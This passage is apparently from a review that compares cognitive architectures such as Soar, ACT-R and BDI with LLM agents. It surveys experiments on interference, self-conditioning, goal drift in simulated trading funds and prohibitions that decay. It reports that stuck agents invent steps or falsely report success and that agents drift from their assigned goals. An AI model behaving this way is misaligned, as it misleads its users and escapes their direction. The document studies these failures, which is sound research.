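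4. The searches fail, so the agent asks the user, who supplies the password for the test copy. An operator in the substate attaches the password to the parent state, which makes it a result.
5. Application rules in the parent state can now complete the command. Soar deletes the substate, including the list of places the agent searched and any intermediate guesses. The password stays because it belongs to the parent.

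The parent state stays active during a subtask. Soar processes states from oldest to newest in every phase of the cycle, so a change in an older state can end a subtask before anything in the newer states acts on the change. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding which of two blocks to move when a child throws one of them out of the window. The impasse disappears because the agent no longer has anything to decide. Soar learns nothing, since the agent didn't solve the problem.

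A substate also has no direct connection to perception or motor commands. Both go through the top state, so reasoning there can monitor everything the agent does to the outside world. The top state would be a natural place to check the prohibition on the production database, although somebody still has to write the rule.

An ordinary LLM agent does the same search in the context that holds everything else. Its directory listings, failed logins and abandoned ideas pile up after the user's instruction and stay there until compaction. Its evidence of being stuck is usually an error message, one tool result among many. In Soar, the architecture writes the record of an impasse, and the agent's rules can read that record but can't create or change it. Laird identifies this kind of status data as the agent's only source of information about the current state of its own processing. A language model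 can write "I am blocked", but it generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text.

A substate doesn't guarantee a good decision. Reasoning in one takes time, and Laird notes that an agent can monitor the time and, if little is left, settle for a poor or even random choice.

### Beliefs that disappear with their grounds

Soar can also withdraw conclusions. If a rule derives a fact from other facts, the derived fact lasts only as long as the rule's conditions hold. The facts that support a conclusion are called its justification. For example, a robot might have a rule that proposes moving forward when nothing blocks its path. When an obstacle comes into range, the condition fails and Soar removes the proposal, without needing another rule to detect that it has become dangerous.

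The coding agent might conclude "the tests can't run" from "the test copy refuses connections". Soar would retract that conclusion, and anything that depended on it, as soon as the test copy accepted a connection. In an LLM agent, "the tests can't run" stays in the context, and the later message about a successful connection is just added to it. The model may infer that the old sentence no longer holds, but the scaffold doesn't remove it.

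Soar can't treat every belief this way. When an agent counts something, each new total replaces the one it was computed from, so it can't depend on the old total staying in memory. Soar therefore lets the results of applied operators persist. This creates a problem in substates, where a result can persist after the facts it depends on in the parent state have changed.

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011; first published in 2003) analyses this problem in TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft. TacAir-Soar had more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked over ten deep. In one scenario, an agent counts the aircraft in its area, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive attack. Then an enemy plane flees, making the numbers equal. The agent's rules now call for an offensive attack, but the old count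 persists in a subtask, so the agent keeps defending. Its partners may act on the assumption that it has switched.

The obvious remedy is to write a rule for every case in which the count could go out of date. Wray and Laird found this costly and incomplete, because a programmer has to foresee every interaction between a subtask and all the levels above it. Agents with gaps in these rules broke in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. Wray and Laird wanted the architecture to do the work instead, and they describe two ways of doing it:

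- **Assumption Justification** records which higher-level facts each persistent belief depends on. When one of those facts changes, Soar removes only the beliefs that depended on it. In a flight simulator, this took at least twice as long as running the original agent, and the records kept growing during manoeuvres that lasted minutes. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of items in a subtask.
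- **Dynamic Hierarchical Justification** keeps one list of dependencies for the whole subtask. If anything on the list changes, Soar deletes the subtask and the agent starts it again if necessary. The work grows only in proportion to the number of items, but the agent may have to redo reasoning that was still valid. In the aircraft example, it would have to count all the planes again.

Soar adopted the method that takes less computation. The manual illustrates the need for it with an exploration robot that decides to travel to a distant place because it has plenty of power. If its power reserves fail and nothing connects that fact to the decision, the robot keeps going.

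This protection covers only substates. The manual advises programmers to put anything the agent must remember in the top state, where it persists even if the reasons for it no longer hold. Soar's long-term store of facts has no automatic retraction either, and an LLM agent's notes file is much more like that store than like a substate. Soar's retraction mechanism is therefore a reason to expect stale conclusions within an LLM agent's run, but it gives less reason to think Soar's own agents would avoid stale notes from earlier runs.

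### When to give up a goal

An agent also has to decide when a goal is no longer worth pursuing. The most developed theory of this comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, which distinguish what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. These commitments, called intentions, are supposed to persist, because an agent that reconsiders every decision at every step gets little done.

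In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three levels of commitment. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with single-minded commitment also stops if it believes success has become impossible. An agent with open-minded commitment keeps an intention only as long as it still has the underlying goal. If no password for the test copy exists any more, a blindly committed agent keeps trying to run the tests, while a single-minded one gives up. If the user decides to scrap the feature under test, only the open-minded agent stops. The single-minded agent carries on because the tests can still be fixed.

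These definitions don't specify how often an agent should check. Ideally it would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its mind, but it can't know that in advance. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested different policies in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and vanish and an agent earns points by filling them in time. Bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly because they wasted less time deliberating. Cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity, did better when it changed fast because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and noticed new opportunities.

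The right level of commitment therefore depends on how much the environment changes while the agent works. An agent editing files that nobody else touches can be bold, but one working on a database that several people are changing should check more often. The trade-off is simpler in Tileworld because its agents always know what earns points. A coding agent may have misunderstood its goal, and checking more often against the same misunderstanding won't help.

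### How Soar turns a solution into a rule

Once a Soar agent has resolved an impasse, it would be wasteful to repeat the work whenever the same problem comes up. Chunking prevents this by compressing the reasoning in a substate into a new production rule. Suppose the coding agent solves the password problem from memory this time. It recalls that the company keeps database passwords in a shared vault, finds an entry with the same name as the test copy, and attaches that entry to the parent state. Soar then builds a rule as follows:

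1. It detects that a rule in the substate has created a result, namely the vault entry now attached to the parent state.
2. It finds the facts that this rule's conditions matched.
3. It keeps the facts that belong to the parent state, such as "the selected operator is to run the tests" and "this database needs a password". These will be conditions of the new rule.
4. It traces each fact that existed only in the substate back to the rule that created it, and repeats the process until it has found all the facts in the parent state that the result depended on.
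5. It replaces particular names with variables where the reasoning didn't depend on the name, and keeps any constraints between them. Here, the vault entry must still have the same name as the database.
6. It adds the rule to procedural memory immediately, with the conditions on the "if" side and the result on the "then" side.

The next time the agent needs a password for a database that has a matching vault entry, the rule supplies it in one step, without an impasse.

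*Varieties of learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) summarises how much chunking reduced work in early systems. Learned rules helped most when the agent met nearly the same problem again. Within a single run of R1-Soar, which configured VAX computers, chunking cut the effort by a factor of 3.6 when the system started with no rules for choosing among its options, and by a factor of 1.7 when it already had a full set. On a second run of the same task, solutions were 20 to 200 times shorter, but learning on one configuration task did little for different ones. Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms, used 90 to 97 percent fewer decision cycles when it designed the same algorithm again, but at most 20 percent fewer when it designed a different one.

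### Rules that apply too widely or too narrowly

If the trace misses a fact that the solution depended on, the learned rule will lack that condition and will fire in situations where the solution is wrong. Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell described such over-general chunks in 1986.

One cause is how the agent chose among its options. Suppose the vault has one entry for the test copy and another for the production database, and a rule in the substate prefers entries for test copies. The agent picks the right entry, but the rule that returns the result never tests whether the entry is for a test copy, because the preference has already ruled out the other entry. For many years, chunking ignored such preferences because its designers assumed they made a search faster without affecting whether its result was correct. The learned rule would then be "if running the tests needs a password and the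 vault has one for this project, use it". If the only entry for the next project is for the production database, the agent would use that one.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, gives another example, in which a programmer marks an operator as the worst available so that the agent uses it only after everything else has failed. The operator works, and Soar learns a rule from it. If the rule omits the condition that everything else had failed, the agent will try its last resort first. A coding agent that once had to rebuild a database from scratch could learn this way to rebuild databases routinely.

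Current versions of Soar also trace back through the preferences that were necessary for a choice. They always include requirements and prohibitions, and they include other preferences if these helped decide the outcome. This makes the rules narrower, but rules can also be too narrow. In an older version of Soar, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules, many tied to particular digits. In a later version, the same agent learned 8 general rules for the same skill, because Soar recorded why each rule had matched as well as what it had matched.

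Even with this machinery, Soar's developers are cautious about chunking. Chunking is off by default, and it requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, so that the same situation always leads to the same result. Soar therefore doesn't build chunks from choices based on numerical estimates of reward. ACT-R's safeguard is to give a new rule a low value, so the rule has to be learned several times before it replaces the original steps, whereas a Soar chunk takes effect after a single episode.

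An LLM agent that writes a lesson into its notes usually has none of these protections. The model samples its decisions, so a second attempt might have gone differently. No program traces which facts the success depended on. The lesson includes only the conditions the model wrote down, and it can take effect after one episode. Unlike a production system, a language model can read "use the vault password" and recognise from general knowledge that a production database calls for more care, but experiments are needed to test whether it does so reliably.

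### When learning costs more than it saves

The savings that Steier and colleagues report are in units of problem-solving effort such as decision cycles. A cycle can take longer as an agent learns more rules, because Soar has to check their conditions against working memory. Researchers call this the utility problem. Steven Minton, who studied it in a planning program called PRODIGY, expressed the value of a learned rule as follows:

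U = s × f − m

Here s is the average time the agent saves when it uses the rule, f is how often it uses the rule, and m is the average time it spends checking whether the rule applies. The agent spends m whether or not the rule is useful. A correct rule can therefore make the agent slower, and PRODIGY discarded rules whose estimated value was negative.

Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found in 1990 that a few "expensive chunks", learned rules that take a long time to match, can slow Soar down as much as a large number of rules that match quickly. If a rule has ten conditions and three items in working memory could satisfy each of them, there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to consider. An agent could take fewer steps after learning such a rule and still need more time overall. They solved this by restricting how agents represent knowledge. If each attribute of an object can have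 only one value, the number of combinations no longer grows exponentially, though some facts become more awkward to express.

Modern Soar controls the problem better. Laird reports that building chunks adds minimal overhead and that the performance gains are much larger. Soar can also forget learned rules that the agent rarely uses. The older work shows that a growing store of rules needs this kind of management.

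We can apply Minton's formula to an LLM agent by counting tokens. Suppose the scaffold includes a 60-token lesson in every call. Over a task of 50 calls, the lesson adds 3,000 tokens to what the model reads. If it saves 20,000 tokens of searching in each task where it is relevant, it must be relevant in more than 15 percent of tasks to save more tokens than it adds. Companies often charge much less for text that a model processed in an earlier call. If the lesson's tokens are charged at a tenth of the usual price, it saves money when it is relevant in more than about 1.5 percent of tasks. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that irrelevant lessons distract the model, which could matter more than the price.

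### What Soar's developers expect of LLM agents

In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), two of whom are long-standing Soar researchers, look for solutions that recur across cognitive architectures and check which ones LLM agents have. They argue that if independent research groups kept arriving at the same mechanism, a general agent probably needs it.

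Wray and colleagues' main example is ReAct, an early and influential design in which the model writes a thought before it takes an action. BDI agents and Soar generate candidates, commit to one, and can later reconsider whether to keep it, drop it, or return it to the list of candidates. ReAct goes from thought to action without an explicit commitment. Wray and colleagues ask whether adding one would improve its results, but leave the question to experiments.

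They also expect reconsideration to be a weak point. Chat models tend to resist major changes of direction once they have started on a line of text, and they don't reliably withdraw a conclusion when new information calls for it. An LLM agent may therefore combine the disadvantages of Kinny and Georgeff's two policies. It rereads its context at every call, which takes as much computation as cautious behaviour, but it tends to continue what it was doing, as a bold agent would. Deleting old text from the context can help it change course, though only indirectly.

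A common remedy is to ask the model to check its last answer. Wray and colleagues point out that this check may be as unreliable as the answer, so it might need its own check, and so on without end. Soar avoids this regress because a fixed procedure detects impasses without any judgment by the agent.

Wray and colleagues find that LLM agents do only part of what chunking does. Reflexion, for example, saves the model's comments on its failed attempts, but these help mainly when it retries the same task. ExpeL extracts more general lessons, but in a separate training stage, whereas Soar learns while it works. As more agents save the results of their reasoning, they expect the utility problem to return and to require new techniques.

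These arguments are based on design, and the paper has no experiment to test them. An agent without a separate commitment step may still commit to a plan. A model can write "first I will get the password, then run the tests" and stick to it, and a scaffold can keep a to-do list. But the gap does seem real. Fan and Lan found no system among the modern ones they reviewed that combined typed impasses, isolated substates and learning from the solution, and none with the full BDI combination of lasting intentions and reconsideration.

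### Five predictions for LLM agents

**Without an impasse signal, a stuck agent will repeat itself, guess or report success.** A language model always produces some output, so being stuck has to show up as an action or a message. Soar's impasse types suggest which symptom to expect. A tie should lead to an arbitrary choice, and an action that can't be completed should lead to repetition. An agent with no idea what to try should invent a step or say it has finished. To test this, researchers could withhold the password from two groups of agents. For one group, the scaffold would add a status message whenever several commands had failed for the same reason. The other group would get a general reminder of the same length. If both groups improve equally, the impasse signal adds nothing beyond the effect of a reminder. Training is the main complication, because a model that has learned to ask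 for help may do so without the signal.

**Without separate substates, a subtask will displace its parent.** If all the text from a password search stays in the same context as the original job, the agent should be more likely to lose track of that job. If the agent searches in a separate context and returns only the password, an equally long search should do much less damage. ACT-R also predicts that long subtasks do harm, but Soar is more specific about what the separate context must contain. Rules in a substate can read everything in the parent state. Many scaffolds give a helper agent only a short description of its assignment, which may omit the prohibition on the production database. Soar therefore predicts that isolation will protect the main goal but cause new violations if the helper can't read the parent's constraints.

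**Without justifications, stale beliefs will persist.** Errors should occur mostly in conclusions drawn from a fact that has since changed. An agent told that the test copy is working again will probably report this correctly. But it may still follow its earlier plan to check the code by reading it, which made sense only while the tests couldn't run. The prediction is wrong if agents update such plans as reliably as they update the fact itself. They might do this well while the plan and its reason are both in the context, since the model can reread them together. The risk should be greatest after compaction has kept the plan but dropped the reason.

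**Agents will over-apply lessons that they store without conditions.** To test this, researchers could give agents two versions of a lesson, such as "rebuild the database if the tests fail" and "rebuild the database if the tests fail and it is a disposable copy". Both versions should help equally on jobs with a disposable copy, but the shorter one should cause more damage elsewhere. Because a model can often supply an obvious condition from general knowledge, the difference should be largest when the missing condition depends on a local fact, such as which of two similarly named servers holds customers' records.

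**Adding lessons to memory will eventually lower an agent's performance.** Performance should rise with the first lessons, level off and then fall, even if every lesson is true and has the right conditions. Early lessons are likely to cover common problems, while later ones apply less often but still take up space or compete in searches. Replacing the later lessons with the same amount of unrelated text would test whether input length is enough to explain the decline. If the unrelated text does equal harm, it is. If the lessons do more harm, the agent is probably also losing time or accuracy in deciding which of them apply. A scaffold that deletes rarely used lessons should delay the decline, and one that retrieves only the relevant lessons might avoid it.

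## Experiments that alter what an agent has in its context

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so researchers can change an agent's history by editing the text it reads next. They can leave the goal in place, replace what comes after it, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the change. Because the goal is still in the context, any departure from it is goal drift rather than goal loss.

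Some of these experiments test one component of an agent's work, such as recalling the latest value of something that keeps changing. Others test whole agents that have a goal, tools and many turns. The component tests isolate causes better, but they don't show whether an agent will act on what it recalls, since a model that can recall a rule may still break it. Most of the models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, and the newest in early 2026.

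### Recalling the latest of many values

Psychologists call interference proactive when older material makes it harder to recall newer material, as when someone types their old password, and retroactive when newer material makes it harder to recall older material. A coding agent could suffer from both. If the test copy of the database has moved three times, the agent may use an old address instead of the current one. If the user prohibited changes to the production database on turn 1, everything since then could interfere with the agent's recall of that rule.

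Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured proactive interference with a long list of updates. Each item paired a category with a value, such as "visual art: Pollock", and later items gave the same category new values. The list interleaved up to 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values, and the model had to report the last value for every category. The models, all current in the first half of 2025, ranged in size from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-V3 and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

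Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it fell about as much from 4 values to 40 as from 40 to 400. At 400, all but one of the mid-sized models scored zero. Wrong answers after few updates were usually values from just before the last one, but after many updates the models gave much earlier values or ones that had never appeared. Telling the models to disregard the earlier values helped only slightly. People also suffer from proactive interference, but their accuracy levels off after a certain number of updates.

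More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. They kept the list at 46 categories with the same number of updates and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, was almost always right with two categories and less than 5 percent right with 46. Input length can't explain that difference, but neither can the stale values in the context, because they also stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ACT-R is right that similar text interferes more than unrelated text.

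Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on similar lists, asking for either the first or the last value. The models included o1 from 2024, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from the second half of 2025. With 300 values per category, the models recalled the first value 25 percent of the time and the last 3 percent. Every model did better on first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually do better on recent ones. The gap varied widely between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

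ACT-R can account for only part of this. In ACT-R, a cue such as "visual art" weakens with the logarithm of the number of values linked to it, which looks a lot like Wang and Sun's curve. But a weaker cue makes all of those values less active by the same amount, so it should produce blanks rather than stale answers. Among the errors on last values, Chattaraj and Raj counted 43 percent blanks and 56 percent earlier values from the right category. Decay should also have favoured the last value. Suppose the last of 300 values comes 46 items before the question and the first comes 13,800 items before the question. With the usual decay rate of 0.5, the first value is almost 3 units less active than the last, so ACT-R should rarely retrieve it.

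These models therefore do show competition between similar items, but the wrong item, the earlier one, has the advantage. This slightly helps the database rule, because it was given in turn 1. A user who changes an instruction halfway through the job has more reason to worry.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) offers the explanation that every stored item takes part in every attention computation of a standard transformer, and nothing selectively suppresses the stale ones. This explanation must be incomplete, because Claude Opus 4.5 handled both questions about equally well. Training can evidently teach a model to give old values little weight.

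Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable relationship between size and resistance. Chattaraj and Raj also report that, with 200 or more values, session scores were usually either above 85 percent or below 5 percent. Gradual forgetting should produce scores in between. The extreme scores could mean that a model sometimes adopts the wrong procedure for the whole list, such as reporting early values throughout.

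### Errors that lead to more errors

Long jobs consist of many small steps, each with some chance of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with the simplest case, in which a model gets every step right with the same probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

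H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p is 0.99 and s is 0.5, H is 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 increases H to 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in p makes the feasible job about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all the necessary knowledge is in the context. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from spring 2025 almost always got the first step right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. According to the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent would do as well.

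Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

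Large models that answer without writing out their reasoning first (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, released between December 2024 and July 2025) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. The more errors Sinha and colleagues put into the history, the more new errors these models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less susceptible to their own errors.

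Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode largely avoided self-conditioning, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Showing them only the last few turns reduced it, but this works only because the task requires nothing from earlier turns except the running total.

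ACT-R and Soar would both predict that agents improve with practice, through strengthening in ACT-R and chunking in Soar. An ACT-R model could strengthen a false fact by using it repeatedly, but here the running total changes at every turn, so there is no false fact to strengthen. The models seem to pick up a general pattern of making errors, which counts against applying either theory directly to LLM agents. We would expect this pattern from next-token prediction, because a text full of bad arithmetic will probably continue with more of it.

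Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic tests. They judged that about 20 percent of failures resembled it on GAIA, which poses questions for a general assistant, 33 percent on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment because nobody manipulated the agents' histories, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is still hard for the same reason.

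### A counter that breaks when unrelated text arrives

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) edited the text in front of each new step instead of the model's past answers. The paper appeared in October 2026, but its main model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, was about 18 months old. The model received 400 records, one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had seen, copy a short code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval scored each part separately.

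Without inserted text, the counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on each of two machines. Serval then placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before every record. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while the model's handling of the current record showed no clear change. The scaffold left the blocks out of the history, so they didn't accumulate, and at step 100 they made the input only about 800 tokens longer. Input length therefore probably had little to do with the counter's failures.

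The counter also failed when the added text was potentially useful. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates, but the counter failed in all 20 runs. In 8 runs on one of the machines, Serval also tried repeating the task's rules before every record. The counter failed in 6 of them, and the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all 8. This is a small test on a small model, but it is a reason to test reminders before assuming they are harmless.

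In a follow-up without the irrelevant blocks, Serval changed one of the model's past answers by adding 10 to the counter. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct previous number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Reminders also worked while the irrelevant blocks were present. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the blocks alone, in 19 with the blocks and some neutral text, and in none with the blocks and an exact reminder at every step. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but the count later failed again in 4 of those. In 5 runs, it had no visible effect, and the model continued from its own last number.

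This doesn't look like a memory that fades after one reminder and needs another, because in those 5 runs the correct number was the more recent of the two and the model still didn't use it. Serval makes only a cautious claim about the cause, since the task asked the model to carry its count forward. The exact reminders also came from the experimenter's program, which always had the right number. A real agent would need another reliable source for it.

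The duplicate test gives mixed evidence on the effect of distance. After step 200, the model missed 20 of 80 repeats of codes seen 150 steps earlier but only 8 of 80 repeats of codes seen 300 steps earlier, whereas decay would produce the opposite pattern. The older records were all among the first 100, so their early position may have helped. False alarms rose from 1 of 3,860 new codes in the first half to 39 of 3,740 in the second. Interference from the growing number of similar codes would explain this increase, but the context was also getting longer.

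### A trading agent that has to return to its goal

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whole agents in a simulated investment fund. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Every quarter, the agent received new prices and money to invest. Some stocks served its goal, and others served a rival goal, in this case profit.

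Arike and colleagues created the conflict in two ways. In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that supported the rival goal but contained no orders to adopt it. In the other, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal, and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The real goal stayed in the context throughout.

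Drift through actions is the drop, relative to a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal, in the share of available money that the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks. If that share is 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Drift through inaction is the rise, relative to the baseline, in the share of the final portfolio made up of stocks from the temporary phase that the agent failed to sell. If that share is 5 percent in the baseline and 30 percent in the test, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and drift in the opposite direction counts as 0.

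When the prompt stated the goal only briefly, all four models drifted from it in response to the emails. Their action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with profit as the goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

The emphatic prompt was less effective when the agent had to change course. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, it left only a few old stocks unsold. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought mostly the right stocks, but it left more of the old ones unsold as the temporary phase got longer.

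These results agree with ACT-R's prediction that a long subtask makes it harder to return to the main goal. ACT-R also predicts that agents will tend to skip clean-up, such as selling the old stocks. But the experiment can't test that prediction, because the agents never had to do the same task before meeting their temporary goal.

### Distance or copied behaviour?

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the goal and the decision and gives the model more examples of itself pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these causes by replacing parts of the history.

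To test distance, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Except for Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than with the real history, and it rose only slightly with length. Distance alone therefore seems to matter little. But a repeated token is about the least distracting text possible, so a long stretch of real but unrelated work might do more harm.

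To test whether copying could explain the drift, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's responses and the tool results with random strings. An agent that copied these strings would fail to use its tools and get the highest possible drift score. Drift rose with the number of random responses, and the models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to be more affected. Competition between goals can't easily explain this, because random strings don't promote profit or any other goal. However, most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

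Another experiment swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Sonnet took over from GPT-4o mini, it bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own history. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, but swapping histories proved useful for testing newer models.

### Newer models that inherit drift

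*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with five models released in 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had to maximise profit while messages argued for protecting the environment. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps. This result alone does not show that developers have solved the problem.

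Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted from the goal, and had each newer model take over for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. All the models took over from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

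Models found it harder to take over after a change of goal. GPT-4o-mini pursued the environmental goal for 32 steps, as the prompt instructed, then failed to switch properly to profit over the next 10. Of the models that took over at that point, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within 10 steps. Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks.

The word "inherit" is ambiguous here because Menon and colleagues score the portfolio as it stands at each step, including the stocks the new model received from its predecessor. A model can therefore get a bad score by doing nothing, without copying any bad decisions. Qwen and Gemini did make the portfolio worse after the first kind of takeover, which is better evidence of copying. Keeping the old stocks is still a failure, because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including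 the money in those stocks.

In another experiment, an agent maximised profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt as if the goal had always been to minimise emissions. The profit goal no longer appeared in the prompt, but the agent could still see its own earlier trades. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

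The result for Qwen and Claude is hard to explain as competition between two written goals, because the researchers had removed one of those goals from the prompt. The agent received messages favoring profit in this phase, which may have contributed. But most of these models had resisted similar messages in the basic experiment, so their past actions were probably the deciding factor.

Obedience to the system prompt does not fully explain the models' ranking. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and an opposing instruction in a user message, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini or the ordinary Claude, yet it was among the models that drifted most after a takeover. Inherited drift also depends on the task. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o-mini's history in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite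 pressure to prioritise the sickest. That task required only sorting a queue, with fewer tools and choices than the trading simulation.

### Rules about what not to do

The database rule is a prohibition, and obeying it adds no record of compliance to the context. If an agent is told to start every message with a certain word, each message it writes adds an example of compliance that it can see on later turns. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests whether agents follow instructions like this for longer than they follow prohibitions.

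In this experiment, an agent investigated a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, a user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded separate results for each rule for only four: Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, and Nemotron Super 120B, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, from early 2026.

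Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. The first two figures are 22 and 10 of 30 reports, so the fall is much too large to be chance. But they describe one rule in one model. The results for each prohibition are much less uniform:

| Share of reports that obeyed the rule, turn 5 → turn 25 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
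|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headings marked with # | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Nemotron's compliance with the ban on bullet points went up and down. Not all required outputs persisted either. Qwen was supposed to end each response with a fixed marker but did so in only 23 to 47 percent of reports.

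Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but the table fits a narrower reading better, that prohibitions decay when they oppose a model's habits. The rules that weakened most were those against bullet points and code blocks, which models often use in technical reports. A long report also offers many chances to add a bullet point, while a single incident number satisfies the requirement, and Gamage didn't adjust for report length. The agent also read the rules in a file on turn 2, so they reached the model as tool output rather than in the system prompt, where a prohibition might last longer.

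ACT-R's base-level equation would predict the asymmetry. If time is counted in turns, a requirement the agent has met on each of the last 23 turns has a base level of 2.1, and a prohibition it read once, 23 turns ago, has a base level of −1.6. But this calculation gives every prohibition in the file the same disadvantage, and compliance with most of them stayed high. The theory would need another term for how strongly the model tends to do what each one prohibits.

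Gamage favours a different explanation, that the rules receive less attention as other text accumulates, but the experiment had no access to the models' attention weights. Gamage acknowledges that copying could also contribute, because a bullet point the agent used on turn 10 is still in its context on turn 16. Separating the two causes would require giving the model a long history without any violations, as Sinha and colleagues did with arithmetic.

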